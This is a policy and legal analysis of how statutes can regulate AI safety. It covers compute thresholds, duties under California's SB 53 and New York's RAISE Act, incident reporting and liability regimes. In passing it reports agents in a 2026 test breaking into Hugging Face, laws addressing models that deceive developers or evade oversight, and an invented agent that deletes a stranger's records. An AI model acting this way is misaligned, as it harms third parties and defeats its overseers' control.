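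Parliament then added its own duties by passing a Digital Duty of Care law on 25 November 2026, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). The law sets minimum safety standards for online services, including AI chatbots. The government had introduced the bill only in October, with penalties of up to A$109.2 million (Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms*). It had already held a review and a consultation, so the whole process took much longer than the bill's passage through Parliament. Still, a government with enough support can pass a statute in less time than industry and a regulator may spend arguing over a code.

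### What an enabling clause must contain

In March 2024 the Indian government acted without a clear enabling clause when it issued an advisory telling companies to obtain its permission before deploying certain AI models. The IT Act contains no express power to license AI models. Mohanty and Sahu record that the government withdrew the advisory after sharp criticism and issued a milder one.

A sound enabling clause sets the purpose and limits of the power, whom the regulator must consult, how Parliament can stop a draft, and what legal effect the code has. In India, setting the purpose and limits also protects the clause from being struck down, because the Supreme Court has held since the *Delhi Laws Act* case of 1951 that a legislature must settle the essential policy and may delegate only the detail.

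The clause below is invented. "The Authority" stands for whichever regulator the statute chooses.

| Clause | Annotation |
|---|---|
| (1) The Authority shall issue a code of practice to reduce the risk of death, injury or serious psychological harm from AI systems offered to the public. | *Purpose.* A court can measure the whole code against these words. "Shall" obliges the Authority to act, where "may" would let it do nothing. "Offered to the public" includes free services. |
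| (2) The code shall cover testing before release, the protection of children and the reporting of serious incidents. | *Minimum content.* This guards against the problem Woods saw in Britain, where the regulator concentrated on what the statute named. |
| (3) The code shall not create a criminal offence, require a licence or alter a definition in this Act. | *Limits.* The British AI power has a similar limit: ministers cannot use it to change the Online Safety Act's definition of "harm". |
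| (4) Before issuing or amending the code, the Authority shall publish a draft and its evidence, allow 60 days for comment, and consult developers, deployers, consumer groups, independent experts and people harmed by AI systems. | *Consultation.* Naming the groups keeps the Authority from hearing only from companies. If it skips this step, a court can quash the code. |
| (5) The Authority shall lay the draft before Parliament for 40 days, and shall not issue it if either House rejects it. | *Parliamentary control.* This is stricter than the IT Act, under which rules can take effect first and both Houses must agree to annul or change them. |
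| (6) A developer or deployer shall follow the code or show that its own measures protect people at least as well. | *Legal effect.* Companies can use better methods, but they have to prove that the methods work. |
| (7) A court shall take any relevant provision of the code into account. | *Use in court.* This follows section 50 of the British Act. Any protection from lawsuits for following the code would need a separate clause. |
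| (8) The duties in this Act apply from 1 January 2028, whether or not a code is in force. | *Start date.* A slow regulator cannot postpone the duties, as it could in Britain. |

Line 6 also affects consumer claims. In India, a legal duty can set the standard for whether a product is defective, so a company that neither followed this code nor matched it would probably have sold a defective product, if a chatbot counts as a product. A code that only recommended measures, as the British codes do, would give the victim a weaker argument.

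### The objection to delegation

Critics object that enabling clauses move lawmaking from elected members to officials, or to the companies the law is supposed to control. A UK House of Lords committee described a "democratic deficit" in a report. Members cannot amend secondary legislation (rules made under a statute). They must accept or reject all of it, so they very rarely reject it. A member who thinks one chatbot rule is too weak could oppose it only by voting against all the others too.

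The British AI power drew this criticism in 2026. It is what British lawyers call a "Henry VIII" power, one that lets ministers rewrite parts of an act of Parliament. Baroness Kidron, a member of the Lords who campaigns for children's safety online, complained that the "very broad power is not matched by substance" (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)). Yan's article adds that companies may find it easier to lobby a few ministers than a whole parliament, and may later challenge the rules on the ground that they lacked ordinary scrutiny.

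On 2 March, before Kidron spoke, the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) argued that the evidence needed to write detailed duties into the bill was not yet available, and that waiting for another suitable bill would cause delay. It also pointed to the limits on the power: ministers can use it only for two stated purposes, the new duties must resemble existing ones, and both Houses must approve the regulations. In the UK Parliament's *The Legislative Process*, the Lords Constitution Committee accepts that delegation is reasonable for details that need frequent updating. Tests for AI models are a very clear example of such details.

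The argument that delegation is faster has held up less well. Ministers took the power in April 2026 but did not open a consultation on using it until 8 December. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, with regulations to follow later that year, according to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Ministers did not need another bill, but they still had to decide what the rules should be.

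The objection is strongest against codes that industry writes. The eSafety Commissioner's *eSafety statement regarding industry codes and standards* confirms that Australia's Parliament can disallow a standard written by the Commissioner but not a registered industry code. Rules written by the regulated companies therefore receive less parliamentary scrutiny than the regulator's own. The Commissioner's rejection of the 2025 drafts shows that a determined regulator can make up for some of this, but a code's quality should not depend on who holds the office. To use industry's technical knowledge, a drafter can let companies propose a code and still send it through the parliamentary stage in line 5.

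Whoever writes the code, the statute rather than the code should settle who owes a duty, who can sue and what a victim must prove. These rules determine people's rights, and they need revising far less often than a test for self-harm. Putting them in the statute lets legislators debate and amend them one by one.

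## Deciding who is covered and what they must do

A statute can assign safety duties to companies based on the computing power they used to train a model, their revenue, what the model can do or what people use it for. The two best-known American laws on frontier models combine computing power with revenue. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and applies from 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, then signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely follows California's law (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

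Both laws deal with "catastrophic risk", which they define narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. Neither law covers a companion chatbot that encourages one user to self-harm, however powerful the model behind it. A drafter who copies these laws will need to add other duties for ordinary harms.

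### Choosing a threshold

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual steps of arithmetic. Engineers often estimate the total as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, needs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations and is just over the line. With half the parameters it would need 6 × 10^25. It would then escape both American laws but still be six times over the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 for its heaviest duties on models.

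The main attraction of a compute threshold is that a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins. But compute measures the effort that went into a model, and a better training method can produce the same abilities with less. A dangerous model may fall below the threshold, while harmless ones rise above it as computing gets cheaper. The Center for Data Innovation warns of both errors. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, cited the first in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, arguing that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered.

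Outsiders also struggle to check the figure. The Washington think tank CSIS compares frontier AI rules in *Toward a Federal Framework*, using estimates that put only three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. CSIS infers that SB 53 would cover only their developers, xAI and OpenAI. That count is almost certainly too low, because developers seldom publish the training compute of their newest models.

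Revenue determines which developers have the heavier duties. Under SB 53, a "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's amendment replaced a test based on computing with the same revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. This spares small companies the paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with billions from investors and no products on sale could train the most capable model in the world without having to publish a safety framework. A company whose annual revenue first passes the threshold in March also avoids the heavier duties until the following January.

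The revenue test also limits who faces civil penalties. A smaller frontier developer must still publish a basic report on each model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But SB 53's penalty clause, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, and New York's main penalty clause apply only to large frontier developers, so neither penalizes a smaller developer that breaches these duties.

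Capability is difficult to use as the test for who is covered, even though it is what makes a model dangerous. A developer can find out whether its model can help to design a pathogen only by testing it, and testing is one of the duties that the definition is supposed to trigger. The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used capability in one of the two definitions that LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses. That definition covered large, widely applicable models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security.

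Capability works better as a correction to a compute threshold. The EU's AI Office can designate a model below 10^25 operations as posing a systemic risk, which subjects it to the heaviest duties. An early version of California's SB 53 had a weaker provision, later dropped, that let the attorney general warn the legislature about smaller developers but not add them without a new statute. Michigan's pending bill, H.B. 4668, uses cost thresholds instead to try to catch cheap but powerful models. It would cover a model that took more than $5 million of computing to develop if its developer had spent over $100 million on models in the past year. CSIS thinks the aim is to reach models like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million.

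A test based on use applies regardless of the model's size. The EU AI Act's list of "high-risk" uses covers many systems that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or grade students, even small ones. A list misses uses its drafters did not think of, and one built around official decisions about people will probably miss companion chatbots. A list can also cover software that does something trivial in a sensitive field, such as sorting job applications by date, so the Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. A test based on use works well for deployers, who choose what a system is for, but less well for developers of general-purpose models, who cannot foresee every use.

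A compute threshold combined with a power to designate smaller models is probably the best available way to decide who has frontier duties. Revenue should affect only how much paperwork a company must complete, not whether it can be penalised for hiding an incident.

The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour numerical thresholds over judgements about capability, although outsiders cannot easily verify compute.

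### Modified, downloadable and internal models

Developers often improve a model long after its original training, so a compute threshold needs a rule for which training counts toward it. SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold.

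It is less clear whether a start-up is covered when it modifies somebody else's frontier model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", so a start-up that adds a little fine-tuning is probably not covered. In Europe, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its provider (the AI Act's word for a developer) once the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

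Neither rule covers the many businesses that adapt a model for customer service or legal research. But a company can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it. A drafter could close this gap by also covering anyone who knowingly removes a safeguard against catastrophic misuse, however little computing they use.

Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, for anyone to download. SB 53 does not exempt these developers. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so the developer must publish a report when it releases the weights. After that, the developer cannot see most of what people do with their copies and cannot recall them. This makes testing before release more important, and the tests should include versions of the model with the safeguards removed, because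 some users will remove them.

A power to shut models down has the same limit, because it could stop a model on its developer's servers but not the copies on other people's computers. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but CSIS found that none of the later state bills it examined had kept the idea. It returned in November 2026 in recommendations to strengthen California's law. As *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced, they would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

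A developer may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. A code that covered only released models would miss this internal use, including the period when the developer knows least about the model. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. New York's version is safer because the developer can use a different schedule only if the regulator agrees. In both states these summaries are confidential, and the public report is due only when the developer deploys the model to others.

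### Duties for developers

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework that addresses ten subjects. They include how the company decides that a capability has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it responds to incidents. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details but must describe what it left out and why. The RAISE Act copies most of this, but the text published by the New York State Senate requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while SB 53 requires only a description of "how" the company approaches them.

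Neither law lists the tests a developer must run. A large developer has to summarise its risk assessments and their results no later than the day it deploys a new model, but it decides in its own framework what to assess. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures. If the developer publishes them on the day of release, outsiders also have no time to object beforehand. A drafter who wants testing to affect the decision to release could require developers to send the results to the regulator some weeks before release.

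Legislators have argued most about whether somebody outside the company must do the testing. California's SB 53 gained a requirement to use outside evaluators in July 2025 but lost it before the final vote, and New York removed a similar requirement after industry opposition. Developers in both states need only disclose how much outsiders were involved. Illinois's S.B. 315 requires outside evaluation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts it as the third state law on frontier AI.

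The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires independent evaluators. A company can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find suitable experts. Such experts may be scarce, but the second exception gives companies a reason not to look hard for them. The code should at least require a company to describe its search.

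Security duties require developers to protect model weights from theft. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring, so every other safeguard depends partly on this one. SB 53 lets each company set the level of protection in its own framework. The AI Act itself requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and the physical equipment that holds them. Neither law prescribes specific security measures, and a statute probably shouldn't, but it could name the attackers that the protection must withstand, such as criminal gangs or dishonest employees.

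#### Incident reports

California requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, while New York allows 72 hours. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one did, so a company can't gain time by delaying its conclusion. In both states, a developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A report made within three days will often be incomplete, so both laws let the developer amend it.

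The EU code sets the deadline by the type of harm:

- two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure
- five days if it is a major breach of cybersecurity
- ten days if someone dies
- fifteen days if it seriously harms health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The deadline is longer for a death than for a cybersecurity breach. One sensible reason is that a breach can spread while the company investigates, and it may take time to learn whether a model contributed to a death.

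The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, SB 53 did not cover the hack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake.

The gap arose because the law's four grounds for a report don't include a break-in at another company. Two require death or bodily injury, and another requires harm on the catastrophic scale. The last covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

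Incident reporting is supposed to warn of disasters, so it should start before one happens. Aviation regulators learn from near misses as well as crashes, and AI regulators can do the same if the code requires a report whenever a model enters a system without permission or escapes a test environment. The November recommendations call for wider incident reporting in California. A code for ordinary harms would add a category for the death or serious injury of a single user. The EU code already has this category, but only for the largest models.

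#### Whistleblowers and records

Employees may know about an incident that their company has not reported. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" who tells the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and normally share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

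These protections are strong but reach few people, because they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains the model and notices something alarming may not qualify. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group. "Illusion" is a little harsh, since other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower statute. SB 1047 would have included contractors, and a drafter has little reason to leave them out. New York removed whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act altogether.

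A company has to start keeping records first, even though they come last in the working order. According to CSIS, frontier AI rules generally require developers to keep compliance documents for the life of the model plus five years, and the EU AI Act requires ten years. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are weaker because they expressly require developers to keep only the information they redact from their published documents, for five years. A code should also require developers to keep test results, records of changes to the model and the logs surrounding any incident, because regulators and victims need them to reconstruct what happened.

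The table compares the three sets of rules as they stood in December 2026.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code, Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Voluntary way of meeting binding duties in the AI Act |
| Models | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations, or designated |
| Who owes the fullest duties | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Any developer of such a model that signs |
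| Outside evaluators | Disclose any involvement | Disclose any involvement | Required, with two exceptions |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who handle safety risks | No protection in the Act | Relies on the EU's whistleblowing directive |
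| Records | Redacted information, 5 years | Redacted information, 5 years | 10 years |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European fine is for breaching the AI Act, not the code, which companies do not have to sign. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million. New York's original act allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million, but the 2026 amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million.

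### Duties for deployers

SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose no duties on a clinic that offers patients a chatbot built on someone else's model. Yet the clinic decides which patients use the chatbot, what to tell them about it and whether a nurse reads the conversations, and the developer can see little of this.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act gives the deployers of high-risk systems a list of duties that a drafter can adapt:

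- Use the system as the developer's instructions direct, with suitable data. A clinic should not offer a chatbot designed for adults to children.
- Assign human supervision to people with the training and authority to overrule the system.
- Tell people when the system makes or assists a decision about them, and tell workers before using it on them.
- Monitor the system in use and keep its logs for at least six months.
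- Inform the developer and the authorities about serious incidents, and stop using the system if it appears to present a serious risk.

The duty to supervise is the easiest to satisfy on paper. A nurse who must approve 200 chatbot replies an hour has the authority to reject them but no time to read them. A code could require enough time for review and a record of how often the reviewer disagrees with the system, since a reviewer who never disagrees may not be reviewing the replies at all.

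Reporting back to the developer is the main link between the two lists. A clinic that sees one patient receive dangerous advice about a drug may think it a fluke, but a developer that hears the same from 12 clinics can recognise a fault in the model and warn all its customers. For this to work, the code must also require the developer to provide a contact point and act on the reports it receives.

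These European duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 also focused on important decisions about people, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. As first passed, it required deployers to assess a system's impact every year and to notify people before using it to make such a decision. Someone who received an adverse decision could learn the reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Deployers also had to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had discriminated.

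The right of appeal usefully adds to the European list by giving the affected person a way to act on the notice. But Colorado's legislature delayed the law's start from February to June 2026 amid pressure for a narrower version. The 2024 text is therefore more useful as a source of drafting ideas than as evidence that the duties work.

### A general duty of care or a list of measures

All these duties are listed measures, meaning specific things the statute says the company must do. A legislature can instead impose a general duty of care, which requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and leaves the company to work out what those steps are. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harm. New York's original RAISE Act prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm, but the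 amended text does not include that prohibition.

A general duty covers dangers that nobody foresaw when the law was passed. If a new type of chatbot begins to isolate users from their families, a regulator can argue that a careful company would have noticed and acted. However, the company cannot know in advance what will satisfy the duty, because AI has few settled standards of care. A cautious company may spend heavily on the wrong precautions, and a careless one may claim that whatever it did was reasonable. The regulator may also avoid testing the duty in court. In Britain, the online safety regulator's codes concentrated on the subjects that Parliament had named, which suggests that a general duty can go unused for years.

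A list of requirements is clear and easy for officials to check, but a company can complete every item without making anything safer. For example, a developer could publish a framework that addresses all ten of SB 53's subjects in bland language, saying that the company "considers" outside testing and "reviews" risks before release. If the developer then does both, it has probably complied, even if its tests were poor.

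SB 53 is meant to avoid this by making each company's promises binding, with fines for developers that break their own frameworks. This makes a serious framework worth more than a voluntary policy, but it also gives lawyers a reason to remove every precise commitment before publication to reduce the risk of a violation. California's legislature seems to have known that disclosure would not be enough. It wrote in the bill's opening findings that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it did not make due care a legal duty.

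Supporters of disclosure reply that legislators do not yet know which measures work. AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment (2026), defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Lawmakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they act too late. The group nonetheless expects California to need stronger evaluation and better incident reports.

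This was a good argument for starting with disclosure in 2025. It is weaker now, because the hacks of 2026 have shown some of what a minimum standard should cover, such as secure test environments. In November, experts advising California recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use.

*What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) reports that legislators were preparing to review SB 53 less than a year after it took effect. On 7 December 2026, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the act, thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start (*RTFB*, 2026). AB 1 is still a bill, as are the federal proposals.

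A statute can combine a general duty with a list of specific ones. Colorado's original act required reasonable care against discrimination and also listed what companies had to do. A clause for companion chatbots might read: "A developer shall take reasonable care to prevent its models from causing death or serious harm, and shall in particular test each model for the encouragement of self-harm before release." The words "in particular" make testing only one part of the duty. If the drafter wrote "by testing each model" instead, a company could argue that one test for self-harm was all the care it owed.

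## Choosing between negligence, defect and strict liability

A general duty of care becomes a negligence rule once victims can sue to enforce it. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, takes this approach. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), developers and deployers would owe a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. A legislature could instead hold a developer liable for harm caused by a defective model, or strictly liable for any harm its model caused.

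Politicians who call for AI liability often don't say which standard they want. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that AI's "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). That could mean negligence, defect or strict liability. Bessent thinks existing law would work better than new rules, but *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) found few precedents on who pays for the damage a rogue agent does, or on how careful its developer has to be.

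### What a claimant must show

Suppose a small firm uses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to chase unpaid bills. The agent, without being told to, breaks into the computers of an unrelated business and deletes its customer records. The business sues the agent's developer.

Under negligence, the business must show that the developer owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that the failure caused a foreseeable loss. In practice, it has to name a precaution that the developer left out, such as a monitor that halts suspicious commands. The court then decides whether a careful developer would have taken that precaution. American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a runaway barge. In its modern form, a developer is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

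B < ΔP × L,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *ΔP* is the amount by which it reduces the probability of harm, and *L* is the loss.

For AI, *ΔP* is the hardest of the three to estimate, because agents have no long accident record and developers change them every few months. A developer may also argue that nobody could have foreseen the particular chain of events. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence and autonomous agents, rejects this argument because it misplaces responsibility. A court can largely avoid the problem by asking only whether the general type of harm was foreseeable. Unauthorised access by agents is clearly foreseeable after the hacks of 2026.

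Under product liability, the business must show that the agent is a product and that a defect in it caused the loss. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which again requires most of Hand's calculation. Others ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. That test is easy to apply here, since people do not expect billing software to break into a stranger's computers. It is less useful where people have no settled expectations, for example about how much chemistry a chatbot should teach.

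American courts have begun to hear product liability claims against AI developers. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, cited in UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, a court let such a claim proceed against a chatbot developer. *AI as a Product* also points out that a chatbot safe at launch may become harmful later, so a court may have to decide which version of the model to judge. Product liability law may not cover some harms at all. Ramakrishnan lists the storage of model weights, open-source release and use inside the developer's own company among the limits on its scope.

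Under strict liability, the business needs to show only that the agent caused a loss of a kind the statute covers. The court does not have to judge the developer's precautions or the agent's design, but it may have more trouble with causation. Causation is simple to prove if the agent deleted records and there is a log of its commands. But if a student learns chemistry from a chatbot and builds a bomb two years later, the chatbot is one cause among several, along with textbooks and the student's own decision. A statute that imposes strict liability therefore needs to define "caused" carefully.

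### A $2 million precaution

In an invented example, a developer can spend $2 million a year on a monitoring system that cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million harm from 1% to 0.4%. The expected harm falls from $5 million to $2 million. The saving of $3 million is more than the system costs, so a careful developer would buy it. Assume that every victim sues and that the developer could pay the full $500 million. (A developer with few assets would have less reason to take care.)

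| Rule | Developer's expected cost without the system | Developer's expected cost with it | Developer's choice | Expected loss that victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, accurate courts | $5 million | $2 million | Buys it | $2 million |
| Negligence, courts miss the omission | $0 | $2 million | Goes without | $5 million |
| Strict liability | $5 million | $4 million | Buys it | $0 |

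If courts are accurate, a developer without the system faces $5 million in expected damages. A developer that buys it has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, even if the harm happens. If a court awarded damages only for accidents that the system would have prevented, a developer without it would face $3 million in expected damages, which is still enough to make the purchase worthwhile.

Courts might miss the omission because the victims' lawyers never learn that such a system existed. The developer then pays no damages whether or not it uses the system, and saves $2 million by not using it. The total cost to society, counting precautions and expected harm, rises from $4 million to $5 million.

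Negligence can work even if courts miss some omissions. If a court would notice the omission with probability *d*, the developer buys the system when 5*d* is greater than 2, or when *d* is above 40%. If damages cover only the accidents the system would have prevented, *d* has to be above about 67%.

Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $5 million in damages if it doesn't buy the system. If it does, it expects to pay $4 million in total, $2 million for the system and $2 million for the harm that remains. It therefore buys the system, even if no court ever learns that the system exists. The developer makes the calculation that a court would have to make under negligence, and it usually has better information than the court.

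Product liability is less predictable because the result depends on the test for a defect. If victims must prove that a safer design was available, a court that overlooks the monitoring system will also miss the defect. If they only have to show that the model was less safe than people expect, the result is closer to strict liability.

Negligence courts can also demand too much. Suppose another precaution would cost $1.8 million and cut the remaining chance of harm from 0.4% to 0.1%, which would reduce expected harm by only $1.5 million. If the developer expects a court to find it negligent without the precaution, it will pay the $1.8 million to avoid $2 million in expected damages. Under strict liability it would decline, because it would still be liable for any harm that occurred despite the precaution.

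### The Future of Life Institute's two model bills

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is one of two model bills that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, offered to American states as templates for legislation in July 2026. It would treat a frontier model as a product even when customers can reach it only as an online service. According to the bill's findings, product liability law developed around physical goods and has given inconsistent results for software and AI. Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously.

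A victim would still have to prove a defect under the state's existing product law. Section 7 adds three groups of factors for the court to consider:

- *Control*: whether a person could have understood the model and stopped it in time. A stop button that nobody could realistically use does not clear the developer.
- *Safety and security*: whether the developer guarded reasonably against misuse and theft, and dealt with reports of harm.
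- *Testing before release*: whether the tests were thorough and independent enough, and whether the developer repeated them after major changes.

Only the first group is mainly about the model. The other two are about what the developer did, so a court applying them would still have to judge whether the developer took reasonable care, as it would in negligence. They do give victims a useful list of omissions to look for. The bill also deals well with changing models, because the court must consider the model as the developer "designed, released, and maintained" it.

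The bill also covers more companies than the word "frontier" suggests. A developer qualifies if it either used more than 10^26 operations or controls a model that works across at least two areas of thinking and could cause death or severe psychological harm without meaningful human control. Many companion chatbots could meet the second test with far less computing.

The institute's other bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), joins the two tests with *and*, so only the largest developers are subject to it. It makes the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, the legal category that includes blasting. A developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of the following:

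- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

The bill counts deaths, injuries and property damage over any 12 months as well as in a single event. It seems to have been written with bioweapons in mind, but if courts found that one developer's chatbots had caused 100 suicides in a year, the bereaved families might be able to use it. However, a family would not know at first whether it had a claim, because that would depend on 99 other deaths. A sharp threshold also excludes large harms that fall below it. The developer in the example above would face no strict liability for $500 million of property damage alone, so its incentives would depend on how well courts handled negligence claims.

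#### The five-year rule for released weights

Section 5(d) of the ARCH Act would make developers who release a model's weights strictly liable for "all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" that any copy or derived model causes within five years of the release. Suppose a developer releases weights on 1 March 2027, and a group removes the safeguards and uses the model in an attack that kills 200 people in 2030. The developer would be liable if the attack was reasonably foreseeable. This rule would not apply to the same attack in April 2032, because the five years would have ended.

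After five years, an attacker would probably have better models to choose from. That is a plausible reason for section 5(d)'s time limit on liability for released weights, but the limit may not hold. Section 5(b) separately makes developers liable for all catastrophic harm from a frontier model, with no time limit and no requirement that the harm be foreseeable. Anyone who released the weights is part of the "chain of development" that shares this liability, so a victim in 2032 could try to sue under 5(b) instead. A drafter who wants the five-year limit to hold should make 5(d) the only rule for released weights.

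The bill should also clarify what section 5(d) means by a "high-capability AI model", an undefined term that presumably refers to a frontier model. It should say whether the rule covers weights that were already public when it took effect. Developers cannot recall those weights, so liability for them would compensate victims without making the releases any safer.

### Bills on chatbots and agents

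New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would apply a strict standard to much smaller harms. Its central duty is that providers must "ensure that use of their chatbots does not cause injury to a user" (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). They could be liable even if they took all reasonable care in designing and distributing the chatbot. The bill would cover companion, general-purpose and customer service chatbots, and would apply to businesses that offer chatbots as well as those that develop them. It passed its first committee on 19 October 2026 by five votes to one, with one abstention or absence, and was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee in mid-November.

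The bill follows the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model that the Electronic Privacy Information Center wrote with two other consumer and children's groups. The model treats chatbots as products and sets liability standards for the injuries they cause. The word "product" could create doubt about whether a victim must prove a defect. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act*, a bill with almost the same duty, deems chatbots products "for the purpose of strict liability as other product liability actions", and in those other actions the victim has to prove a defect. A company could argue that the phrase brings the defect requirement back, while a victim would point to the plain duty not to cause injury. A drafter who wants liability without a defect should write "whether or not the chatbot was defective".

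Without a defect requirement, the duty is very broad. Someone who burns a hand while following a good recipe from a chatbot has, in a sense, been injured through using the chatbot. Courts would probably find a way to reject the claim, but the statute could exclude it by covering only injuries that result from the chatbot's harmful advice or conduct. The duty is also too narrow in one respect, because it protects users but not the people they harm. New Jersey legislators have a milder alternative in A5090, which was also in committee. It would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 per violation for failing to prevent certain harms, but would give companies a defence if they made reasonable efforts.

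Lori Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It deals with harm that AI agents cause to third parties. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, so the business that lost its customer records would no longer need to identify a missing precaution.

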